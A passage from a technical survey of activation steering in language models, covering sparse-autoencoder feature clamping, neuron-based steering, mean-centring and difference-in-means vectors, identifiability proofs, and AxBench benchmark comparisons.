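Selecting features by output score may also miss useful ones in the middle layers. High input scores occurred mostly in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, while features between these regions usually scored low on both. Yet all the features that Templeton and colleagues used to steer Claude came from the middle layer. A feature that changes a reply's tone or reasoning need not make any particular word likely right after "In my experience,".

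### Adding a direction or clamping a feature

Adding a feature's decoder direction changes the activation to

x′ = x + α dᵢ

where α is the steering strength. Clamping feature i to a level c takes three steps. The first stores whatever the SAE failed to rebuild:

e = x − x̂

The second replaces the level fᵢ with c and leaves every other level as it was. The third decodes the edited levels f′ and adds the stored error back:

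x′ = b₀ + Σⱼ f′ⱼ dⱼ + e

Only feature i has changed, so everything else cancels and the result simplifies to

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

Clamping therefore also adds the decoder direction, but by an amount that depends on how active the feature already is.

For example, take an activation x = (3, 4, 1) and an SAE with two features. The bridge feature has decoder direction (1, 0, 0) and level 2, the weather feature has decoder direction (0, 1, 0) and level 4, and b₀ is zero. The reconstruction is (2, 4, 0) and the error is (1, 0, 1).

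- Adding the bridge direction with a strength of 5 gives (3, 4, 1) + 5 × (1, 0, 0) = (8, 4, 1).
- Clamping the bridge feature to 5 changes the reconstruction to (5, 4, 0), and adding the error back gives (6, 4, 1).

If the next token has an activation of (6, 4, 1) and the bridge feature is already at 5, adding the direction again gives (11, 4, 1), while clamping the feature to 5 changes nothing. Clamping is also safer for removing a concept. On the first token, clamping the bridge feature to 0 gives (1, 4, 1), while adding the direction at a strength of −5 overshoots to (−2, 4, 1).

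The error term matters because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Without it, the model would receive (2, 4, 0) instead of (3, 4, 1) even with no feature edited. Arad and colleagues leave the error term out of their steering equation, so their results combine the effect of steering with the damage from imperfect reconstruction. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* also leaves it out, but passes its unsteered baseline through the SAE, which makes the comparison fairer.

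Some researchers, including Lin and colleagues, use "clamping" for an edit that replaces the activation's projection on the decoder direction instead of the level computed by the encoder. This version needs no encoder. For a direction of length one, the formula is x′ = x + (c − x · dᵢ) dᵢ. In the example, the projection is 3 and the encoder's level is 2, so clamping the projection to 5 gives (5, 4, 1).

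Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at every token and measured c in multiples of its highest activation on the training data. They usually had to go beyond the range seen in training to get interesting results, perhaps because related features normally become active together and they were changing only one. Most of their experiments used values of c between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and could repeat one token indefinitely.

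Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made Claude identify itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on many kinds of programming error. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model report an error in correct code, and clamping it to −5 times its maximum made the model predict the output of buggy code as if the bug had been fixed.

Templeton and colleagues also compared features with difference-in-means vectors built from a handful of examples. The two methods worked about equally well for two of the seven concepts tested, and only the feature worked for the other five, including sycophancy and secrecy. They had chosen the seven from cases where feature steering already worked, and they expected the difference-in-means vectors to do better with more examples.

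### Faults in learned dictionaries

A dictionary's entries may not match the concepts a person would list. One common fault is splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. For instance, an SAE might learn separate features for puppies, working dogs and dog breeds instead of a single feature for dogs. Steering with any one of them would give a narrower result than a user would want when steering toward dogs in general.

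Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for animals and another for dogs. Text about dogs should activate both, which adds 2λ to the loss if the penalty is λ per active feature. If the dog feature's decoder direction also includes the animal component, the dog feature alone can reconstruct the activation, and the penalty is only λ. The SAE then learns an "animal" feature that is inactive on text about dogs. Clamping that feature to zero would leave the animal component in place on such text. Lin and colleagues note that many SAE features suffer from splitting or absorption despite changes to the architecture and training meant to prevent them.

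Some concepts have no feature. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, and even their 34-million-feature SAE was incomplete. Enlarging the dictionary is inefficient, partly because many of the new features are never used. About 2 per cent of the features in the smallest SAE were dead (inactive on all of 10 million tokens), compared with 65 per cent in the largest. The largest SAE had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Jørgensen and Hansen expect the reconstruction loss to favour frequent topics, so the choice of training text may determine whether an obscure subject gets a feature.

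Training the same kind of SAE again can also produce different features, even with identical training data, according to a 2026 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that Jørgensen and Hansen cite. Another training run might have found a missing feature, so its absence is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. For the same reason, labels and steering strengths published for one SAE apply only to that SAE.

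### Steering with neurons

These faults would matter less if the network already contained usable features. The obvious candidates are neurons, the hidden units in each layer's multilayer perceptron. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it has a level and a direction like an SAE feature, but the model learned both during its own training.

Researchers had largely stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen SAE features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. They also checked whether the features merely copied neurons in earlier layers, and found that for 82 per cent of the features they sampled, no neuron in those layers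 had a correlation above 0.3.

Several studies from 2026 support a more favourable view of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

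Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a neuron's apparently unrelated responses often develop from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the 90 per cent figure preliminary and says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as a single job.

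In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested similar claims on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in its expert modules, only some of which run on any given token, raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Written descriptions of the neurons could also be used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

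In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron can make the same contribution in unrelated contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, which covers only the text that activates it, does not mention John.

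Not everyone accepts the broader conclusion. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 22 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if each neuron is readable, a full account of one prediction gets longer as models grow. The Stanford researcher Chris Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review.

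Steering needs only one direction that works, not a full account of the model, so the most relevant evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which uses neurons' output vectors as steering vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on both the text that activated them and what they contributed to the output. These vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did, without an SAE or labelled examples.

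Steering with single neurons removes the need to train a dictionary, but researchers still have to choose a neuron, and a model has even more neurons than many SAEs have features. Some goals may also have no suitable neuron. The low correlations in Claude suggest that some SAE features correspond to combinations of neurons, so a trained dictionary might supply a direction that no single neuron does. For an open model, it now makes sense to search the neurons first and train an SAE only if none of them steers well.

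## What the mathematics shows about leaving out negative examples

Researchers can steer without negative examples by using directions that already exist, such as neurons and SAE features. A simpler method is to steer with the average activation of the positive examples, but this works badly, and the reason shows what negative examples contribute.

### The offset that all activations share

Jorgensen and colleagues write the activation of the i-th positive example as a sum of three parts:

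xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + nᵢ

Here f is the direction of the target behaviour, αᵢ is how strongly the example shows it, b is the offset present in every activation, and nᵢ is everything else about the example. If the nᵢ average to zero over many examples, the mean of the positive examples is

μ₊ = α f + b

where α is the average strength. Negative examples that merely lack the behaviour have the mean b, so subtracting their mean leaves α f. Negative examples that show the opposite behaviour, with average strength β along the same axis, have the mean −β f + b, and the subtraction leaves (α + β) f. The offset cancels in both cases, but the mean of the positive examples alone still contains it.

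The offset can be much larger than the part specific to each genre. Suppose the offset is (10, 0, 0), fantasy adds 2 to the second number, and sport adds 2 to the third. The means for fantasy and sports stories are then (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, so steering with either would push the model in nearly the same direction. This fits the earlier finding that uncentred genre vectors all pointed to the same words. Subtracting the offset leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are at right angles.

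Nobody is sure why the offset exists. ojorgensen found that activations in GPT-2 XL become much more alike after the first layer, so the offset does not come only from the initial token activations. One guess is that the offset preserves information about how strong a feature is. Transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a module. Without an offset, weak and strong versions of the same feature would be identical after rescaling.

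### Whether mean-centring is a contrast

Mean-centring estimates b with the reference mean and subtracts this estimate from μ₊. Jorgensen and colleagues tested it on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, with vectors meant to trigger simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, the plain average of the positive activations gave 29.2 per cent accuracy across six tasks. Subtracting the reference mean raised this to 45.7 per cent.

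*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) also tested mean-centring on GPT-J, using the best layer and strength for each task. Accuracy rose from 32 to 64 per cent on naming capital cities, from 19 to 34 on English-to-French translation, and from 21 to 31 on antonyms. Accuracy on capitalising a word was already 93 per cent and rose by only two points.

The offset may not be the whole explanation. Mean-centring did not help at every layer, and Jorgensen and colleagues could not use the size of the offset to predict which layers would benefit. Postmus and Abreu also got good results without subtracting anything. They used a conceptor, a matrix computed from positive examples alone. Multiplying an activation by it preserves the directions in which those examples' activations are large and shrinks the others. Uncentred conceptors beat mean-centred addition on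 all five reported tasks. They scored 82 per cent on the capitals task, and centring them added less than four points. So the offset seems to be mainly a problem for methods that add an average to the activation.

Mean-centring is non-contrastive by the definition used here, but a little algebra shows how close it is to a contrast. Suppose a fraction p of the reference text shows the behaviour and has the same average activation, μ₊, as the target dataset. Let μᵣ be the average for the rest. The reference mean is then pμ₊ + (1 − p)μᵣ, and subtracting it gives

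μ₊ − [pμ₊ + (1 − p)μᵣ] = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μᵣ)

This vector is 1 − p times the difference-in-means vector whose negative examples are all the reference texts without the behaviour. If 1 per cent of the reference text is fantasy, the fantasy vector becomes 1 per cent shorter and its direction does not change. The user chooses the steering strength anyway, so the shortening makes no practical difference. ojorgensen likewise suggests that mean-centring is the most basic form of counterbalanced subtraction, which is what early work on steering called contrastive subtraction.

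A researcher who leaves out matched negative examples loses the control over confounds that they provide. For example, ojorgensen's fantasy stories all came from ChatGPT and were about eight lines long, so the nᵢ might not average to zero, and a vector built from these stories may also encode ChatGPT's style.

This loss of control does not always matter. Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments and steered it with the mean-centred average of loving texts. This lowered toxicity more than the vector for "Love" minus "Hate" did, though the comparison gave mean-centring an advantage because it used a whole dataset and the other vector used a single pair of words. A mean-centred vector from merely non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity, without making the text much more positive. Subtracting toxic comments from loving ones would have mixed lower toxicity with greater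 positivity.

### How VS2 pushes an image away from the average

Mean-centring adds the same vector to every input, while VS2 computes a new vector for each image. Chatzoudis and colleagues prove from the way this vector is built that it pushes the image away from the SAE's learned centre.

Let x be the image's CLS activation, b the SAE's learned centre, c the list of feature levels, and W the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. The SAE computes c from x − b, keeps only the k levels with the largest absolute values, and reconstructs the activation as

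x̂ = Wc + b

VS2 then takes four steps:

1. Multiply the active levels by a number γ greater than 1 and decode them, which gives γWc + b.
2. Subtract the plain reconstruction. The centre cancels, leaving v = (γ − 1)Wc.
3. Add λv to the original activation, where λ is the steering strength.
4. Rescale the result to the original length of x.

The proof rewrites the third step. Let e = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error, with the opposite sign from the error term used in clamping. Because x̂ = Wc + b,

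Wc = x̂ − b = (x − b) + e

Substituting this into v, and writing a for λ(γ − 1), gives

x + λv = x + a(x − b) + a·e

The term x − b is the image's deviation from the centre. Training initialises b to the average activation of the training images, and as long as b stays close to that average, VS2 contrasts each image with the whole population. This is mean-centring with a target dataset of one image, applied back to that same image. Since nobody specifies a concept, VS2 amplifies whatever is unusual about the image, whether that is the bird or the background.

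In a simple example, an activation has two numbers, the first for how bird-like an image is and the second for how red it is. The average activation for a collection of bird photographs is b = (4, 1), and the activation for the image to classify is x = (5, 3), so its deviation from the average is (1, 2). The SAE has one feature for each number and keeps only the larger deviation (k = 1).

- The redness feature has level 2, and the reconstruction is (4, 3). The error is (4, 3) − (5, 3) = (−1, 0).
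- With γ = 1.5, the amplified reconstruction is (4, 4), so v = (0, 1).
- With λ = 2, the steered activation is (5, 3) + (0, 2) = (5, 5).
- The formula gives the same answer. Here a = 2 × 0.5 = 1, and (5, 3) + (1, 2) + (−1, 0) = (5, 5).
- Rescaling to the original length gives about (4.1, 4.1).

The activation has turned from 31 degrees above the first axis to 45 degrees. If the label "sparrow" lies at 20 degrees and "cardinal" at 50, the predicted label changes from sparrow to cardinal. (CLIP first maps the activation into the space it shares with text, a step that this example leaves out.)

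The formula also shows that γ and λ affect the result only through a, so they act as a single control. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Chatzoudis and colleagues got the best accuracy with γ = 1.5 and λ = 2.1. These values make a equal to 1.05, which roughly doubles each image's deviation before rescaling. Setting γ to 2 and λ to 1.05 would give the same result.

The unwanted term a·e has length a√FVU ‖x − μ‖, where μ is the average activation and FVU is calculated for the single image. When b equals μ, this term is √FVU times as long as the intended push. It is half as long as the push when FVU is 0.25, and longer than the push when FVU is above 1. Chatzoudis and colleagues use this result to switch steering off for images that the SAE reconstructs badly.

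But a perfect SAE would also be unnecessary, because with e = 0 the formula becomes x + a(x − b), which anyone can compute from an average activation without training an SAE. In the example, this gives (6, 5), at 40 degrees, and the label still changes to cardinal. Any advantage of VS2 over this simpler method must come from what the SAE leaves out, such as the small deviation in bird-likeness. The main experiments do not include the simpler method as a baseline, so VS2's accuracy gains do not show how much the SAE contributes.

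### Features that point only one way

VS2 allows negative feature levels, but the ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k rules in most SAEs for language models do not. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that these SAEs therefore use two separate features for opposite concepts. If "man" and "woman" lie at opposite ends of one axis with direction d, a single signed feature could represent them with levels of 2 and −2. An SAE without negative levels needs one feature with direction d and another with direction −d. Trained dictionaries often contain such pairs, and according to Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, this halves a dictionary's capacity.

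One-sided features make it harder to push away from a concept. Suppose the "man" feature has direction (1, 0). On a token with activation (2, 0), clamping the feature to zero gives (0, 0), which is neutral. On a neutral token, the feature is already zero, so clamping does nothing. To move the activation past neutral, a user must find the "woman" feature or subtract a positive multiple of the "man" direction.

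An SAE learns a feature's direction only from tokens on its positive side, so its training doesn't guarantee what steering in the opposite direction will do. Steering by a negative amount is always possible, and it worked for the code-error feature in Claude, but the reverse of "love" might be hate, indifference or nothing coherent. A contrastive vector that uses opposites as its negative examples is built from data on both sides.

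Zhu and colleagues' signed SAE keeps the k levels with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. In one test, a single feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They also steered two language models at two layers each and measured safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On Qwen3-4B at layer 18, the safety score was 17.0 without steering, 78.2 with a standard top-k SAE, 80.6 with difference-in-means and 81.3 with the signed SAE. Across the four settings, the signed SAE beat the standard one by 0.4 to 3.1 points, but difference-in-means was slightly better than the signed SAE in three of them.

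*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another design in which positive and negative evidence share one decoder direction. Either design helps only with concepts that are opposite ends of one axis. If love and hate have separate directions, for example, the autoencoder should represent them with two features.

### Why SAEs misread contrastive vectors

An SAE can break a steering vector into features because the vector has as many numbers as an activation, but the resulting list of features can be misleading. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) found two reasons for this, using a corrigibility vector built from 340 contrastive pairs at layer 14 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

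The first is the missing offset. Ordinary activations have a large negative projection on the direction of feature 4888, so the SAE's encoder adds 86.2 to bring the result back to about zero. The steering vector lacks this offset because the subtraction cancelled it, so the encoder's correction makes the feature look strongly active, at a level of 95. As a check, Mayne and colleagues fed the SAE a vector of zeros, which represents no concept. Feature 4888 came out at 89, and four of the five most active features were the same as for the corrigibility vector. Most of the apparent explanation of corrigibility therefore came from the SAE's correction terms.

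Subtracting the negative examples cancels the offset that activations share, which makes contrastive vectors good for steering but unsuitable as input to an ordinary SAE. Scaling the vector to the length of a typical activation does not help, since no multiple of it contains the missing offset.

The second reason is that a contrastive vector should contain negative amounts of some features. Of the features active on either set of prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative prompts. An SAE that cannot represent negative amounts sets these features to zero, and it can also activate the wrong feature in their place. For example, feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector points away from it. Feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction to feature 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82, so the SAE identified feature 3517 as part of the vector,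 although that feature was rarely active on either set of prompts.

Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE on the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the feature levels. The SAE then processes only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative, but the result includes reconstruction error from both runs. They left testing this to future work. Feature Guided Activation Additions uses the same order, comparing average feature levels between the two sets.

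A later approach trains a new SAE on the differences, so that they become its normal input. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched each positive token's activation with the most similar negative one, subtracted the two, and trained an SAE with only 16 features on the differences. Its decoder has no constant vector, so it must rebuild every difference from its features alone. Feature levels still cannot be negative, but the SAE can learn a separate direction for something the positive examples have less of.

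In one test, the positive texts were answers to medical research questions and the negative texts were answers to general instructions. On one model, the selected features separated the difference between the two sets into cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease. Hiramatsu and colleagues then steered with each direction and had a language model name the main concept that the steering added to each of 128 replies. A direction that stands for one concept should produce similar names. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the selected features averaged 0.33 and the difference-in-means vector scored 0.21. The features had the higher average in seven of eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. Part of this gain came from selection, because the comparison included only features that had passed a filter for relevance and consistency.

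### What identifiability results prove

A direction can have a consistent effect and still mix several concepts. A method is identifiable if enough data would make it recover the true concepts, apart from harmless differences such as their order and scale. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves identifiability for an autoencoder trained on differences between activations.

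Their data are pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. Two descriptions of a picture frame, for example, might differ in colour and material but agree on shape. Nobody labels the differences or says which text is positive. The autoencoder rebuilds the difference between the two activations from as few concept changes as possible. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. **Linearity.** An activation is a linear function of the concepts, x = Ac, where c lists how strongly each concept is present and the columns of A are the concepts' directions.
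2. **Independence.** No direction of a concept that varies within pairs is a combination of the others. There can therefore be no more such concepts than numbers in an activation.
3. **Coverage.** The changes seen across all pairs span the whole space of varying concepts.
4. **Diversity.** For every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must, between them, include changes in every other concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

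The second assumption requires independent directions only for the concepts that differ between the two texts, because subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels the concepts they share. This makes the assumption plausible even though the directions of all a model's concepts cannot be independent under superposition.

Under the first three assumptions, accurate reconstruction is enough to find the right space but not the right directions within it. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) for warmth and (0, 1) for length. The autoencoder could instead learn (1, 1) and (1, −1) and still reconstruct every difference perfectly, but steering with either would change both warmth and length.

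Sparsity rules out this solution. A pair that differs only in warmth has a difference such as (2, 0), which needs one of the true directions but both of the wrong ones, so the wrong directions use more nonzero entries on average. The fourth assumption is necessary because, if warmth and length always rose together by the same amount, every difference would look like (2, 2) and the wrong direction (1, 1) would be the sparser choice. With all four assumptions, Joshi and colleagues prove that the autoencoder recovers each concept's direction up to order and scale. Because the order is unknown and the scale can be negative, a user still has to steer with each direction to learn which concept it represents and which way increases it.

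The theorem also requires the right limit on sparsity, equal to the average number of concepts that change per pair, and an encoder with exactly one entry per varying concept. Nobody knows these numbers for real text. The experiments use a larger encoder and an approximate sparsity penalty. The table gives scores on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for how well the learned entries match known concepts, where 1 is a perfect match:

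| Data | Trained on differences | Public SAE trained on activations | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Training on differences helped most with the simple word pairs, where the assumptions are easiest to satisfy. It helped much less on the three realistic datasets, and a probe that used labels did better on all of them. When the encoder had more entries than there were concepts, steering accuracy rose even though the recovery score fell substantially.

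This method needs no labels or chosen opposites, but every training example is still a comparison. SAEs trained on single activations have weaker guarantees. Nelson and colleagues study only whether two training runs would agree, not whether they would find the true concepts. They prove that fixing the dictionary does not always guarantee agreement, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct activations equally accurately while activating different features.

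They also prove that the feature levels become nearly unique if the dictionary roughly preserves length. For the features active on any two observed activations, the squared length of the decoded vector must stay within a factor of 1 ± δ of the squared length of the list of levels. Opposite features break this condition. If the directions d and −d both have level 1, the list of levels has squared length 2, but the decoded vector is zero. This is one reason Nelson and colleagues adopt the signed top-k rule.

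Even with negative examples, a steering vector is not unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) approximates the effect of a steering vector v on the output as Jv, where the matrix J holds the output's sensitivity to each number in the activation. If a direction u has no effect (Ju = 0), then v plus any multiple of u has the same effect as v, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well. The argument holds for small steering strengths and one prompt at a time. J depends on the prompt, so a direction that has no effect for one prompt may have an effect for another.

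In experiments on two models and five traits, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to contrastive ones and found that the trait scores changed little. They also compared the difference-in-means vector for sentiment in Llama 3.1 with a principal component that pointed more than 120 degrees away from it. The scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. But two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar scores, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. If the result holds, someone who only wants to change the output can use any of the equivalent vectors, but successful steering cannot show that a particular vector is the model's representation of honesty.

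## Benchmarks that steer language models toward named concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores the text that a model writes when steered toward each of hundreds of named concepts. Single SAE features scored below difference-in-means vectors, and both scored far below a prompt that told the model to mention the concept. Later studies got much better results from SAE features, but they chose the features, and often the concepts, differently.

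### How AxBench works

AxBench tests whether a method can make a model work a named concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers each. For each layer they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic feature labels. A typical label is "references to rental services and associated equipment".

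Each concept had 144 training examples, half positive and half negative. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering instructions in ways that included the concept. The negative examples, shared by all concepts, were Gemma's ordinary answers to random instructions. They were neutral text rather than opposites of the concept, so difference-in-means on AxBench is close to mean-centring. Because different models wrote the positive and negative examples, the vectors may also encode a difference in writing style.

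Wu and colleagues scored each steering method in three steps:

1. Give the steered model ten everyday instructions per concept and generate replies at 14 different strengths.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini rate each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and take the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).
3. Choose the strength that scores best on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

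In one test, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With an SAE feature amplified, Gemma called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the attendees, as if reviewing an event. The judge gave this reply 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. Its score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, 3 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2. With a prompt instead of steering, Gemma compared natural selection to an artist refining a sculpture. The judge gave that reply 1, 2 and 2 in the same order, for a score of 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.

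*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which reuses AxBench, scores each reply with a formula that gives 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores 0, although its ratings average 1.33. The lowest score above 0 is 1, for a reply rated 1 on everything, so an average of 0.2 means that at least 80 per cent of the replies scored 0.

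### What AxBench found

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in text. They measured the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some passages without the concept were deliberately hard because they used a related word in an unrelated sense. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | What it uses for each concept | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
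|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Description of the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Positive examples | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Positive examples | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Positive and negative examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | Description of the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with examples | Positive and negative examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
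| Linear probe | Positive and negative examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Positive examples | 0.912 | 0.026 |

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains small additions to a model's weights. LoReFT trains small edits to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

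Difference-in-means beat the label-chosen SAE feature on about 59 per cent of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. The gap was wider at the earlier layer of each model. In the larger Gemma, difference-in-means scored 0.322 against 0.191 at layer 20, but only 0.158 against 0.140 at layer 31. Even difference-in-means averaged only 0.239, so at most 24 per cent of the replies it steered scored above zero.

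Choosing SAE features with labelled examples improved detection but not steering. For each concept, Wu and colleagues selected the feature whose activation best separated the positive examples from the negative ones. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Similarly, the linear probe had nearly the best detection score but one of the worst steering scores. Both results fit Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that respond to a concept and features that produce it.

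A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection, so a method can recognise many of these concepts from vocabulary alone. Labelled examples may therefore have favoured features that respond to words associated with a concept.

### Strong steering without negative examples

LoReFT steered three times as well as difference-in-means without training on negative examples, so strong steering does not require a contrast. But LoReFT is more flexible than a single added vector, so its lead doesn't measure how much negative examples help.

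The supervised steering vector is a closer match to difference-in-means. It is one vector, trained to make the positive responses more probable and then added at one layer. It scored only 0.026, but later work traced this to the steering strength, which Wu and colleagues had fixed at 1 during training, rather than to the lack of negative examples. Bao and colleagues list results for layer 20 of the larger Gemma. The vector scored 0.024 with the strength fixed, 0.788 when researchers varied the strength during training and chose one afterwards, and 0.821 when they trained the strength together with the direction. Difference-in-means had scored 0.322 at the same layer.

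Bao and colleagues also trained vectors with an objective that uses negative examples. It pairs a response containing the concept with a neutral response to the same instruction, and rewards the model for preferring the first. The table compares the two objectives using the steering strength learned in training.

| | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
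| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector added at every token, positives only | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Vector added at every token, with negatives | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Vector added at four prompt tokens, positives only | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Vector added at four prompt tokens, with negatives | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The objective with negative examples scored higher in every comparison, but only by 0.03 to 0.07. Some of that gain may come from the different training formula rather than the negative examples. The gain is also much smaller than the increase from 0.024 to 0.788 that came from handling the steering strength better.

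The Qwen results extend AxBench to a larger model from another family, using 100 concepts instead of 500. The best trained vector beat prompting on Qwen. Bao and colleagues did not run difference-in-means or SAE features on that model, so the results don't show how those two compare outside the 2024 Gemma 2 family.

### Whether the benchmark is fair to SAEs

The automatic labels put SAE features at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels, mostly written by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns, and that the SAEs' poor scores partly reflect this. If a label is wrong, the other methods can still learn from examples written to fit it, but the SAE has to use a feature that represents something else.

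The list of concepts, however, favours the SAEs. Because every concept began as a feature's label, the dictionary always contains at least a nominal match. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept of their own has no such guarantee. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) raises a related problem, that unsupervised methods discover different features and so share no natural list of concepts. It therefore compares each method with a baseline of difference-in-means vectors derived separately for the concepts that method found.

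No SAEs were available for the instruction-tuned version of the smaller Gemma, so Wu and colleagues used ones trained on the base model, the version before instruction tuning. The larger Gemma had no such mismatch, because its feature list came from an SAE for the instruction-tuned version. The mismatch probably had little effect on the scores, since SAE features averaged 0.164 on the smaller model and 0.166 on the larger one.

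Wu and colleagues also didn't use the strongest version of difference-in-means. They averaged activations over all the tokens of each instruction and answer, whereas *Where Steering Signals Come From* got its best vectors from the last token of the prompt. Adding an SAE feature's decoder direction scored 0.165, but clamping the feature scored only 0.088.

The scores also vary between laboratories, which is a more basic problem. When Arad and colleagues reran the label-chosen features without their output-score filter, the score at layer 31 of the larger Gemma was 0.247 higher than in the original. They had to sample their own instructions because the originals were not public, and they suspect that the judge's ratings are also unstable. The increase is more than ten times the original gap between difference-in-means and SAE features at that layer. They did not rerun difference-in-means, so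 the ranking of the two methods at that layer is uncertain.

SAEs have also scored poorly in other reruns. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested ten concepts at seven strengths each, using AxBench's scoring. The SAE feature scored above zero on only one concept, references to the data format JSON. The paper's own method, which builds directions by retrieval, averaged 0.20. Its directions introduced the concept, with a relevance rating of 0.78 out of 2, but the strengths needed for niche concepts also made the text less fluent and the model worse at following the instruction.

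### Relabelling the features with human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench tested poorly labelled features and so underestimated SAEs. They relabelled the features with users' tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including ones on cooking, law and sports.

Their method treats each feature as a simple classifier. It predicts the tag "baseball", for example, if the feature is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. Comparing these predictions with the real tags gives three counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). The match score is

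F = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

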